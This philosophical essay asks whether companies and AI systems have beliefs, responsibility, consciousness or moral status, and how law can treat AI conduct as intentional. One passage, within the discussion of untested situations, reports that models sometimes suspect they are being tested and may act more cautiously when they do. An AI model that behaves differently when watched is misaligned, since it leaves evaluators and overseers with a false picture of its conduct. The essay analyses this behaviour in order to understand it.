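*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) contrasts the intentional stance with two theories of belief that require different evidence. Dispositionalists determine what a system believes from how it is disposed to act, a view close to interpretivism. Representationalists hold that a system has a belief only if it has an internal representation of the right kind.

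Levinstein and Herrmann have developed the representational approach for language models. They propose that an internal state should count as a belief only if it is accurate enough, coherent with the system's other such states, uniform across topics, and used in producing what the system does. The last condition also matters for evidence about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could estimate a model's preferences from its internal activity while it processed a description of an outcome. This shows that the information is present in the model, but the model might not use it. The failed incentives suggest that the models did not use this information, at least when writing essays.

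Ward counts an AI system as an agent to the extent that describing it with beliefs and goals is useful, and treats this as essentially equivalent to saying that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The two are not equivalent, because it is useful to say that a chess computer wants to win even though it can do nothing outside chess. Similarly, the preferences of the models in the incentive experiment were very useful for predicting one kind of choice but useless for predicting how well the models would write. An interpretivist who wants to exclude such cases has to require separately that the system adapt across a range of environments, since usefulness alone does not imply this.

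In 2025 David Chalmers proposed a way to discuss language models without first settling what belief is. He defines a system as having a "quasi-belief" that it is raining if people can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that it is raining. Interpretivists will say that a quasi-belief of the right kind is a belief. Those who think belief also requires consciousness or a certain internal organisation can accept that a chatbot has quasi-beliefs but deny that it has beliefs.

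The term "quasi-belief" is more neutral than "as-if belief", because saying that something has only as-if beliefs denies that it has real ones. It would suit companies equally well. Velasquez and French could both agree that National Semiconductor had a quasi-intention to skip its tests, but they would still disagree about whether a real intention requires anything more. The new term also doesn't make the ascriptions any more accurate. An interpreter who says that a model has a quasi-desire to save lives still has to explain why the chance to save them did not affect its essays.

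### Success through imitation

People are quick to find minds in fluent text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". Coherence, self-reference and expressions of emotion suggest a mind to readers, even when they are not good evidence of one. In the 1960s, users credited the simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues point out that a model's ability to hold a long, consistent conversation could simply strengthen this effect.

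The statistical tests do not depend on a reader's impressions, so pareidolia cannot explain their results, but imitation might. A model that reproduces what people have written about which outcomes are better will give largely coherent answers to a questionnaire whether or not it wants anything. Imitation would also explain why coherence was lower on personal freedom, where people disagree, than on life and species. And it would explain why the preferences had so little influence on effort, since a model can repeat that saving lives is good without any tendency to try to save them.

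An imitator may still acquire desires. Children learn many of their values from what adults say, and those values become their own partly because the children begin to act on them when nobody is asking about values. Researchers could look for the same development in a model by giving it a long task that involves dozens of small decisions. One of the model's stated preferences should help to predict these decisions, but none of them should resemble a question about preferences. If the preference predicted the decisions better than the instructions and the developer's training did, imitation of other people's opinions would be a much less plausible explanation.

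### Situations that nobody has tested

If the cheese lies under a lamp in every experiment with MacDermott's mouse, an observer who thinks the mouse wants cheese and one who thinks it wants light will both predict its movements perfectly. Both goals score 0.69, and more experiments of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If somebody moves the lamp away from the cheese, one observer's predictions will start to fail. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the circumstances tested, and suggest that true goals might be the ones that still predict behaviour when circumstances change.

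Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a more general conclusion in 2021, in comments on jbkjr's essay. Many arguments about the dangers of AI rely on the prediction that a system will do something it has never done before, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. But if being an agent only means being predictable from the intentional stance, then people have only observed that the predictions succeed in familiar circumstances. Shah asked why they should continue to succeed in unfamiliar ones, such as those in which the system could cause human extinction.

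jbkjr replied that we can require the ascribed beliefs and desires to predict behaviour in new situations too. To expect that they will, we need further assumptions about how the system works, such as what kind of goals its training tends to produce. Shah agreed. The reply keeps predictability as an account of what we mean by "agent", but it concedes that a record of success cannot by itself justify the predictions that matter most. People rely on similar assumptions when they predict one another. We expect a stranger to avoid a fire they have never seen before because we know a good deal about human beings in general, and we know much less about language models.

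The same problem arises with firms. Predictions that assumed electricity companies understood their market were least accurate in newly opened markets. But an analyst predicting what a company will do in a crisis can at least rely on what people generally do in crises, because people will make the decisions.

Another difficulty is that an AI system may suspect it is being tested, and recent models sometimes write that they do. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, its test results show how it behaves in only one unusual kind of situation, however varied the tasks.

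If a model behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, that would be some evidence of agency. Suppose engineers run the same task many times, changing only the clues that it is a test, and the model behaves more cautiously whenever the clues are strong, whatever form they take. An observer could predict this by ascribing to the model a belief that it is being tested, whereas a fixed rule would have to list every possible clue. But the observer would still not know what the model wants, because a model that wants to be cautious whenever it is unsure of its situation would behave the same way here as one that wants only to pass its tests. To tell them apart, researchers need a test that the model mistakes for real use, and such tests become harder to design as models get better at recognising them.

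## What follows for responsibility, consciousness and moral status

If the airline passes the predictive standard, it acts on beliefs and desires of its own. So does a mouse, but we don't hold mice to promises or give them the right to vote. Even French later gave up the version of his view in which corporate intentions were enough for moral personhood. Any further claim about a company, such as that it is responsible, is conscious or has moral status, needs another premise, and usually a different one for each claim.

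### Holding a company to its word

Pettit argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents, which can speak for themselves and commit themselves by what they say. People can interpret a dog or a simple robot, but neither can offer an interpretation of itself, as a company can through the spokespeople its rules authorise.

Suppose the airline tells an airport that it will fly a certain route next summer, and then doesn't. If it had only reported its intention, as an outside analyst might, it could say that it had misread the evidence about what it intended. Pettit thinks that speakers normally go further and avow an intention. They speak as someone who is making up their mind, so they can't later claim to have misread it. If they promise, they also give up the excuse that they changed their mind.

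| What the speaker does | Can say "I misread my own mind" | Can say "I changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an intention | yes | yes |
| Avows an intention | no | yes |
| Promises | no | no |

Speakers have a good reason to give up these excuses, because others are more willing to rely on speakers who do. A company's members have the same reason to stand behind its spokespeople. If the finance director signs for a loan, unhappy shareholders can't avoid repaying it by arguing that the director was wrong about the company's intentions, because the director settled them by signing.

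Thomas Hobbes thought a corporate body has no mind of its own and only borrows one from a ruler or a mechanical majority vote. Pettit answers that majority votes on related questions can contradict each other, a problem called the discursive dilemma, so nobody could do business with a group that simply followed them. When members correct these contradictions, they construct a view that belongs to the group.

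Pettit distinguishes holding someone responsible from identifying a cause, as when we say that a hurricane destroyed a street, and from training, as when we reward or scold a dog. Training tends to fail with people once they realise what the trainer is doing, but we can hold people responsible openly. We expect them to live up to what they have said, or to common standards they have not disowned, and we rebuke them if they fail without a good excuse. To be fit for this treatment, an agent must face a choice that matters, be able to judge the options by shared standards, and be able to act on that judgement.

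Pettit imagines a company that denies meeting these conditions because it can't judge whether selling toxic food is wrong. He replies that the company contradicts itself, since it needs the concept of wrongness to make the claim. This reply is weak because a machine could play a recording of the claim without understanding it, and if a spokesperson understands the claim, that may show only that the spokesperson has the concept.

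Pettit has a better answer to a company that says it knows what is right but has no means of supervising its staff. He argues that if the company could set up inspections, it already has the capacity to act on its judgement. Being able to acquire an ability is not the same as having it, since someone who could learn Mandarin may not speak it yet. But Pettit allows the company this excuse for its first failure or two, and we can fairly blame a company that has had years to start inspecting its food and hasn't.

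Even an agent with all these capacities may fail because of a chance breakdown, as when a person's neurons misfire or an airline loses an email. Pettit would still blame the agent in many such cases. He regards holding people responsible as a practice for regulating behaviour, and it would regulate nothing if we excused every failure with a natural cause.

This view of blame also explains why Pettit wants to hold companies responsible as well as their staff. Individual employees often have reasonable excuses, such as ignorance of the consequences or fear of losing their jobs. If we accept those excuses and never blame the company, people can incorporate to do profitable harm with little risk. If Bhargava and Velasquez object that the company depends on what its members do, Pettit can answer that the company's own procedures often make its members' failures likely.

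Successful predictions would establish very little of this. An analyst might use a secretive firm's aims to predict its behavior well, even if the firm never explained itself or made a promise to anyone. Pettit's argument depends on whether a company can say things and stand by them, which we have to check separately.

### Corporate guilt

Some philosophers think that an agent can be fully responsible only if it can feel guilty about what it has done and indignant about what others do to it. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that companies can meet even this requirement. They describe beliefs, desires and free action by their functions, argue that rational agency requires only states with those functions, and try to show that companies can have such states. Then they apply the same method to guilt and indignation.

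Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals. It is committed to making a profit and protecting the environment, and it develops a new product line in a way that serves both aims. Its staff carry out the plan whether or not they share those aims. If the environmentally responsible version were ruinously expensive, Acme would probably weaken its commitment to the environment. If that version were popular, Acme would advertise it.

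Suppose Acme finds that it has been polluting a river. On a functional account, a state much like guilt might lead Acme to treat the pollution as its own wrongdoing, stop it, compensate the people downstream and change the procedures that allowed it. A press release expressing regret would not be enough. If Acme took these steps before anyone outside the company noticed the pollution, that would be one sign that its guilt was not feigned.

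Björnsson and Hess argue that if this kind of argument shows that companies have equivalents of beliefs and desires, it also shows that they can have equivalents of guilt and indignation. They accept that some readers will instead conclude that functionalism about moral agency is wrong. Their claim also depends on how real companies work, and many companies may have no department that looks for the company's own past wrongs.

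The remaining disagreement is about what blame is for, which predictive success cannot settle. Acme's response is all we could ask for if we blame wrongdoers to make them recognise and repair what they did, but it lacks something essential if we also blame them so that they will suffer remorse. In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument against blaming military robots. He argued that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment must be able to cause suffering.

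### AI systems as moral agents

List distinguishes moral agents from merely intentional ones, and thinks AI systems, like companies, could be either. In *Group Agency*, he and Pettit say that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between options that could be good or bad, has the understanding and evidence to judge them, and has enough control to choose between them. A chess computer doesn't meet these conditions because it can't judge whether a move is morally right or wrong, however well we can predict its moves from its desire to win.

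An observer could test part of this by changing the morally relevant facts of a case. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients a doctor should see first. If the system moves a patient up the queue when told that the patient is in danger, ignores whether the patient is rich, and does the same in cases unlike any it was trained on, it is responding to at least some moral considerations. Critics could still doubt that it understands them. But anyone who accepts the way a company forms and acts on judgements as evidence that it understands moral considerations has to accept the same kind of evidence from a machine.

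List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. The proposal covers systems such as driverless cars and medical or military systems that make their own decisions, but not floor-cleaning robots or automatic trains in tunnels. A liability arrangement might, for example, require a hospital to compensate patients for its system's mistakes, and it would work whether or not the system had any beliefs.

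A system that reliably makes good moral judgements may prevent harm, but it has no money to compensate anyone it does harm. A liability arrangement pays the victims and gives the hospital a reason to be careful, even if the system understands nothing. It would therefore be sensible to require such an arrangement even for systems that meet List's conditions for moral agency.

### What it is like to be a company

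*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) distinguishes two senses of consciousness, awareness and experience. Awareness is having information and being able to attend to it, report it and act on it. Experience is what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing the red of a ripe tomato or having a headache.

List thinks that companies and other organised groups can literally be aware of things. The FBI can be aware of some facts in an investigation and not others. A university can "sleep" over the holidays, when its offices close and its email accounts send automatic replies, and "wake up" if the press uncovers a scandal. Awareness is a matter of function, so we can often learn about it by studying behaviour.

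Pettit defended a kind of group consciousness in a 2018 article, "Consciousness Incorporated". According to *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, Pettit wanted a mild kind that would interest philosophers without being too "challenging and mysterious". Schwitzgebel could not tell exactly what Pettit was committed to about experience. A company that can state its beliefs and answer for them plausibly has the mild kind if it amounts to awareness, but if it includes experience, Pettit needs a premise beyond conversability and prediction.

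List calls such a premise a bridge principle, because it connects how a system functions with what it experiences. The argument from prediction would work best with the principle that every intentional agent has experiences. List rejects this principle because it would probably imply that simple robots are conscious, and perhaps thermostats too. Requiring an agent to think about its own thoughts would exclude the robots, but it might also exclude cats and dogs. Requiring a brain like a mammal's would exclude companies without explaining why.

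Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues from materialism, the view that experience depends entirely on how matter is organised. He thinks materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious, because rabbits are biologically so similar to us, and that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, however strange their bodies. If materialists accept this of strangely built aliens, he argues, they should also accept it of groups whose parts are spread out in space.

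The United States, taken as a single thing made of people, then looks like a good candidate for consciousness. It pursues goals, responds to its surroundings in sophisticated ways, monitors itself, and reports on its own condition. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), a blog post announcing the argument, Schwitzgebel left open whether to accept that the United States is conscious, reject materialism, look for a good reason to be a materialist while still denying that the country is conscious, or become more sceptical about this way of doing metaphysics.

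François Kammerer took the third option in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), proposing a principle meant to exclude groups. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may not exclude the groups that actually exist and seems to have been invented just to exclude groups. He also objected that it makes a group's consciousness depend, oddly, on details inside its members.

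Successfully predicting a country or company as if it were an agent could support one step in Schwitzgebel's argument, by showing that it responds to its situation in complex, goal-directed ways. Such predictions do not support the step from complex organisation to experience, which Schwitzgebel bases on materialism and on his judgements about rabbits and aliens. His argument is about a country of hundreds of millions of people and is much less persuasive for an airline.

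List's own answer uses integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that it cannot be divided into independent parts. To measure this, we divide the system into two groups of parts, A and B, set B's states at random, and measure how uncertain this makes A's next state, given its present one. We then swap the roles of A and B and add the two uncertainties. The measure, called Φ, is the total for the division where it is smallest after adjusting for the sizes of A and B.

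Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If we set one at random, the other's next position is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. The same is true in reverse, so Φ is two bits. If each switch ignored the other and reversed its own position, Φ would be zero. If two copying pairs have no connection between them, each pair has a Φ of two bits, but the four switches together have a Φ of zero because we can separate the pairs without losing anything.

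List thinks a company is more like the four switches than the two, because its departments are fairly self-contained and most of its information processing happens inside its employees' heads. If we replaced some members of its board with random processes, the others would go on functioning much as before. He concludes that a company's Φ is above zero but far below a mouse's. Under the theory, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious, so a company whose members each had a higher Φ than the whole would not be conscious.

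Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but they are less integrated and seem to contribute nothing to experience. A magnetic pulse applied to the cortex produces a widespread and complex response in someone awake, but a local or uniform one in someone unconscious. Critics object that some simple number-crunching systems would have a very high Φ but plainly feel nothing. This objection does not affect List's argument, which requires only that a high Φ be necessary for rich experience.

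Nobody has calculated Φ for a company, though, and doing so would be extremely hard. Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate enough information. That is compatible with List's view of existing companies, since he allows that a science-fiction group might have a much higher Φ. Two colleagues in a meeting exchange far less information than the two halves of one brain, which is a good reason to think List is right about existing companies.

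### Agents that nobody can wrong

In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV held that a corporate body such as the University of Paris could not be excommunicated, because it had no soul to condemn. Lawyers concluded that it could still be held legally responsible and given more ordinary penalties. Many philosophers now similarly hold that companies are moral agents but not moral patients.

Leffler's *Zombies Incorporated* uses our lack of concern for companies as a premise in an argument about what companies are. It defines a standard agent as one with the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being.

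1. If something is a standard agent, we ought to treat it with an important type of moral concern.
2. We ought not to treat corporations with that type of concern.
3. Therefore, corporations are not standard agents.

Leffler supports the first premise by saying that we should respect standard agents' autonomy, care about their welfare and not punish them too harshly. Leffler supports the second with two examples. Few people think companies should vote or join political parties. Few would object to closing a coal company that polluted heavily and spread false claims about the climate, although killing a person for doing as much harm would be monstrous.

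In the welfare example, a country's president has to settle a wage dispute. The workers want a 5 per cent rise, and the companies want to invest the money instead. Either decision would satisfy desires to the same extent, and neither would affect profits, jobs or growth in the long run. Leffler thinks the workers' desires obviously matter more.

These judgements are meant to be more certain than any theory of corporate agency, much as G. E. Moore thought common sense was more certain than surprising philosophical arguments. But widespread agreement is weaker evidence here than Leffler suggests. People once widely agreed that animal suffering hardly mattered, and they benefited from thinking so. People who want to tax, regulate and close companies also have an interest in believing that companies can't be wronged.

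Kenneth Silver argues that we should take corporate moral status seriously. He points out that companies may value different things from people, such as secure assets rather than life or political freedom, so equal concern for them would take a different form. He also thinks we are poor judges of whether something so unlike us is conscious, and should be cautious because so much is at stake. Leffler answers that we treat companies worse than people, not just differently, and that protecting powerful companies that don't need it would also be risky. Leffler's second point is convincing as practical advice, but it is not evidence of whether companies feel anything.

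Realists can reply more simply by accepting the conclusion. The argument from prediction doesn't imply that an airline has a human psychology, which the mouse also lacks. If humans matter because they have experiences and companies have none, we can treat the two differently even if both act on beliefs and desires. The reductio is therefore a problem only for those who give companies the same standing as people.

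Leffler anticipates part of this reply, and suggests that companies are like philosophers' zombies, which function as people do but have no experiences. On this view, a state is mental only if its owner could experience it, so companies only mimic having mental states. This extra premise conflicts with interpretivism. But the judgements about votes, wages and punishment don't support the premise, because they would be just as reasonable if companies had beliefs they could never experience.

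List uses consciousness to defend a difference between corporate responsibility and corporate rights that he and Pettit had asserted in *Group Agency*. An oil company should answer for its spills, but it should have only those rights that serve the interests of people, or perhaps of other conscious animals. It may need the right to make contracts, because people benefit from trading with it, but it has no claim to unlimited political spending if this harms people's interests.

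Some critics doubt that moral agency and moral patiency can be separated so neatly. Stephanie Collins argues that companies can experience moral emotions through their members, for instance when an employee acting in that role feels shame at what the company has done. If this is enough to make the company a fitting target of blame, it might also give the company some claim to moral concern. Leffler replies that these emotions would then matter as much as anyone's, yet nobody worries about a company's feelings when it is punished. A better reply is that the shame already counts as the employee's, and counting it again as the company's would give it twice the weight it deserves.

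Kantian ethics raises a different difficulty because it bases respect on an agent's ability to govern itself by moral principles. Kendy Hess argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) that companies can do this without being conscious, and can even treat their own "humanity" as an end in itself. If so, a Kantian needs a reason not to respect companies as we respect people. Requiring consciousness as well would mean that self-government is no longer enough for respect.

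Leffler proposes a middle position, on which companies may be morally *notable* without being *respectable*. The interests of something respectable limit what we may do to it. We should also take note of something merely notable, but how we do so depends on our own interests. We might preserve a famous old company as we would a historic building, and close it if it became dangerous. Leffler also thinks we can usefully "bluff" by blaming companies that may lack the capacities for real responsibility, as adults sometimes blame small children to teach them. This is close to Pettit's view of blame as a way of regulating behaviour, but Pettit requires companies to have those capacities already.

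List applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks some AI systems could have limited rights and legal personhood without being conscious, if this served people. If an AI system ever had experiences, there might be a case for giving it a stronger moral status, but in 2021 he regarded this as very hypothetical.

### Treating AI conduct as intentional in law

In their 2026 article *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that the law can deal with purposeful AI conduct without deciding whether AI systems have minds. They regard legal intent as a tool for deciding when an agreement is binding, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk. Courts have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts to use it.

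One of their examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and then said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious. American statutes also allow "electronic agents" to form contracts that no human has reviewed. Gervais and Nay say the necessary intent comes from the decision to use the system to make deals.

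Gervais and Nay therefore separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who is responsible for what it does. Suppose the airline uses an AI agent to buy fuel, and the agent agrees to a price that no employee had considered. A court could treat the agreement as intentional in contract law and hold the airline to it. The agent would not become a party to the contract or gain property or other rights. They would use a set of factors to decide when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, so a finding in a contract case would not settle a criminal one.

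Two experiments examined whether AI agents behave in ways that matter to the law. One tested whether agents kept to their goals through a series of failures, and the other whether they invented negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. Such behaviour helps to explain why courts can't always find a person who intended exactly what an AI system did. It would also count towards the predictive standard. But on this proposal, a court that calls an AI agent's conduct intentional is deciding who should bear the consequences. Its decision isn't evidence that the agent has beliefs, just as the collective knowledge doctrine isn't evidence of what a bank knows.

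Under the proposal, people could not escape liability by having a machine do what they would be punished for doing themselves. This closes for AI the loophole that worried Pettit in the case of companies. The proposal works best when an identifiable person or firm is behind the system. Criminal law is harder to apply, because a company that carelessly deploys an AI agent has not intended the particular harm the agent does. Gervais and Nay suggest a targeted use of offences based on recklessness and endangerment.

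Gervais and Nay think that granting AI systems personhood would have unwanted moral implications and no practical benefit that attribution can't provide. List is more open to limited personhood. The difference would matter most if an AI system kept trading after the firm behind it had dissolved, leaving nobody to sue. A court might then want the system to have its own assets to pay damages from, and lawmakers could arrange that for the victims' sake whether or not the system believed or felt anything.
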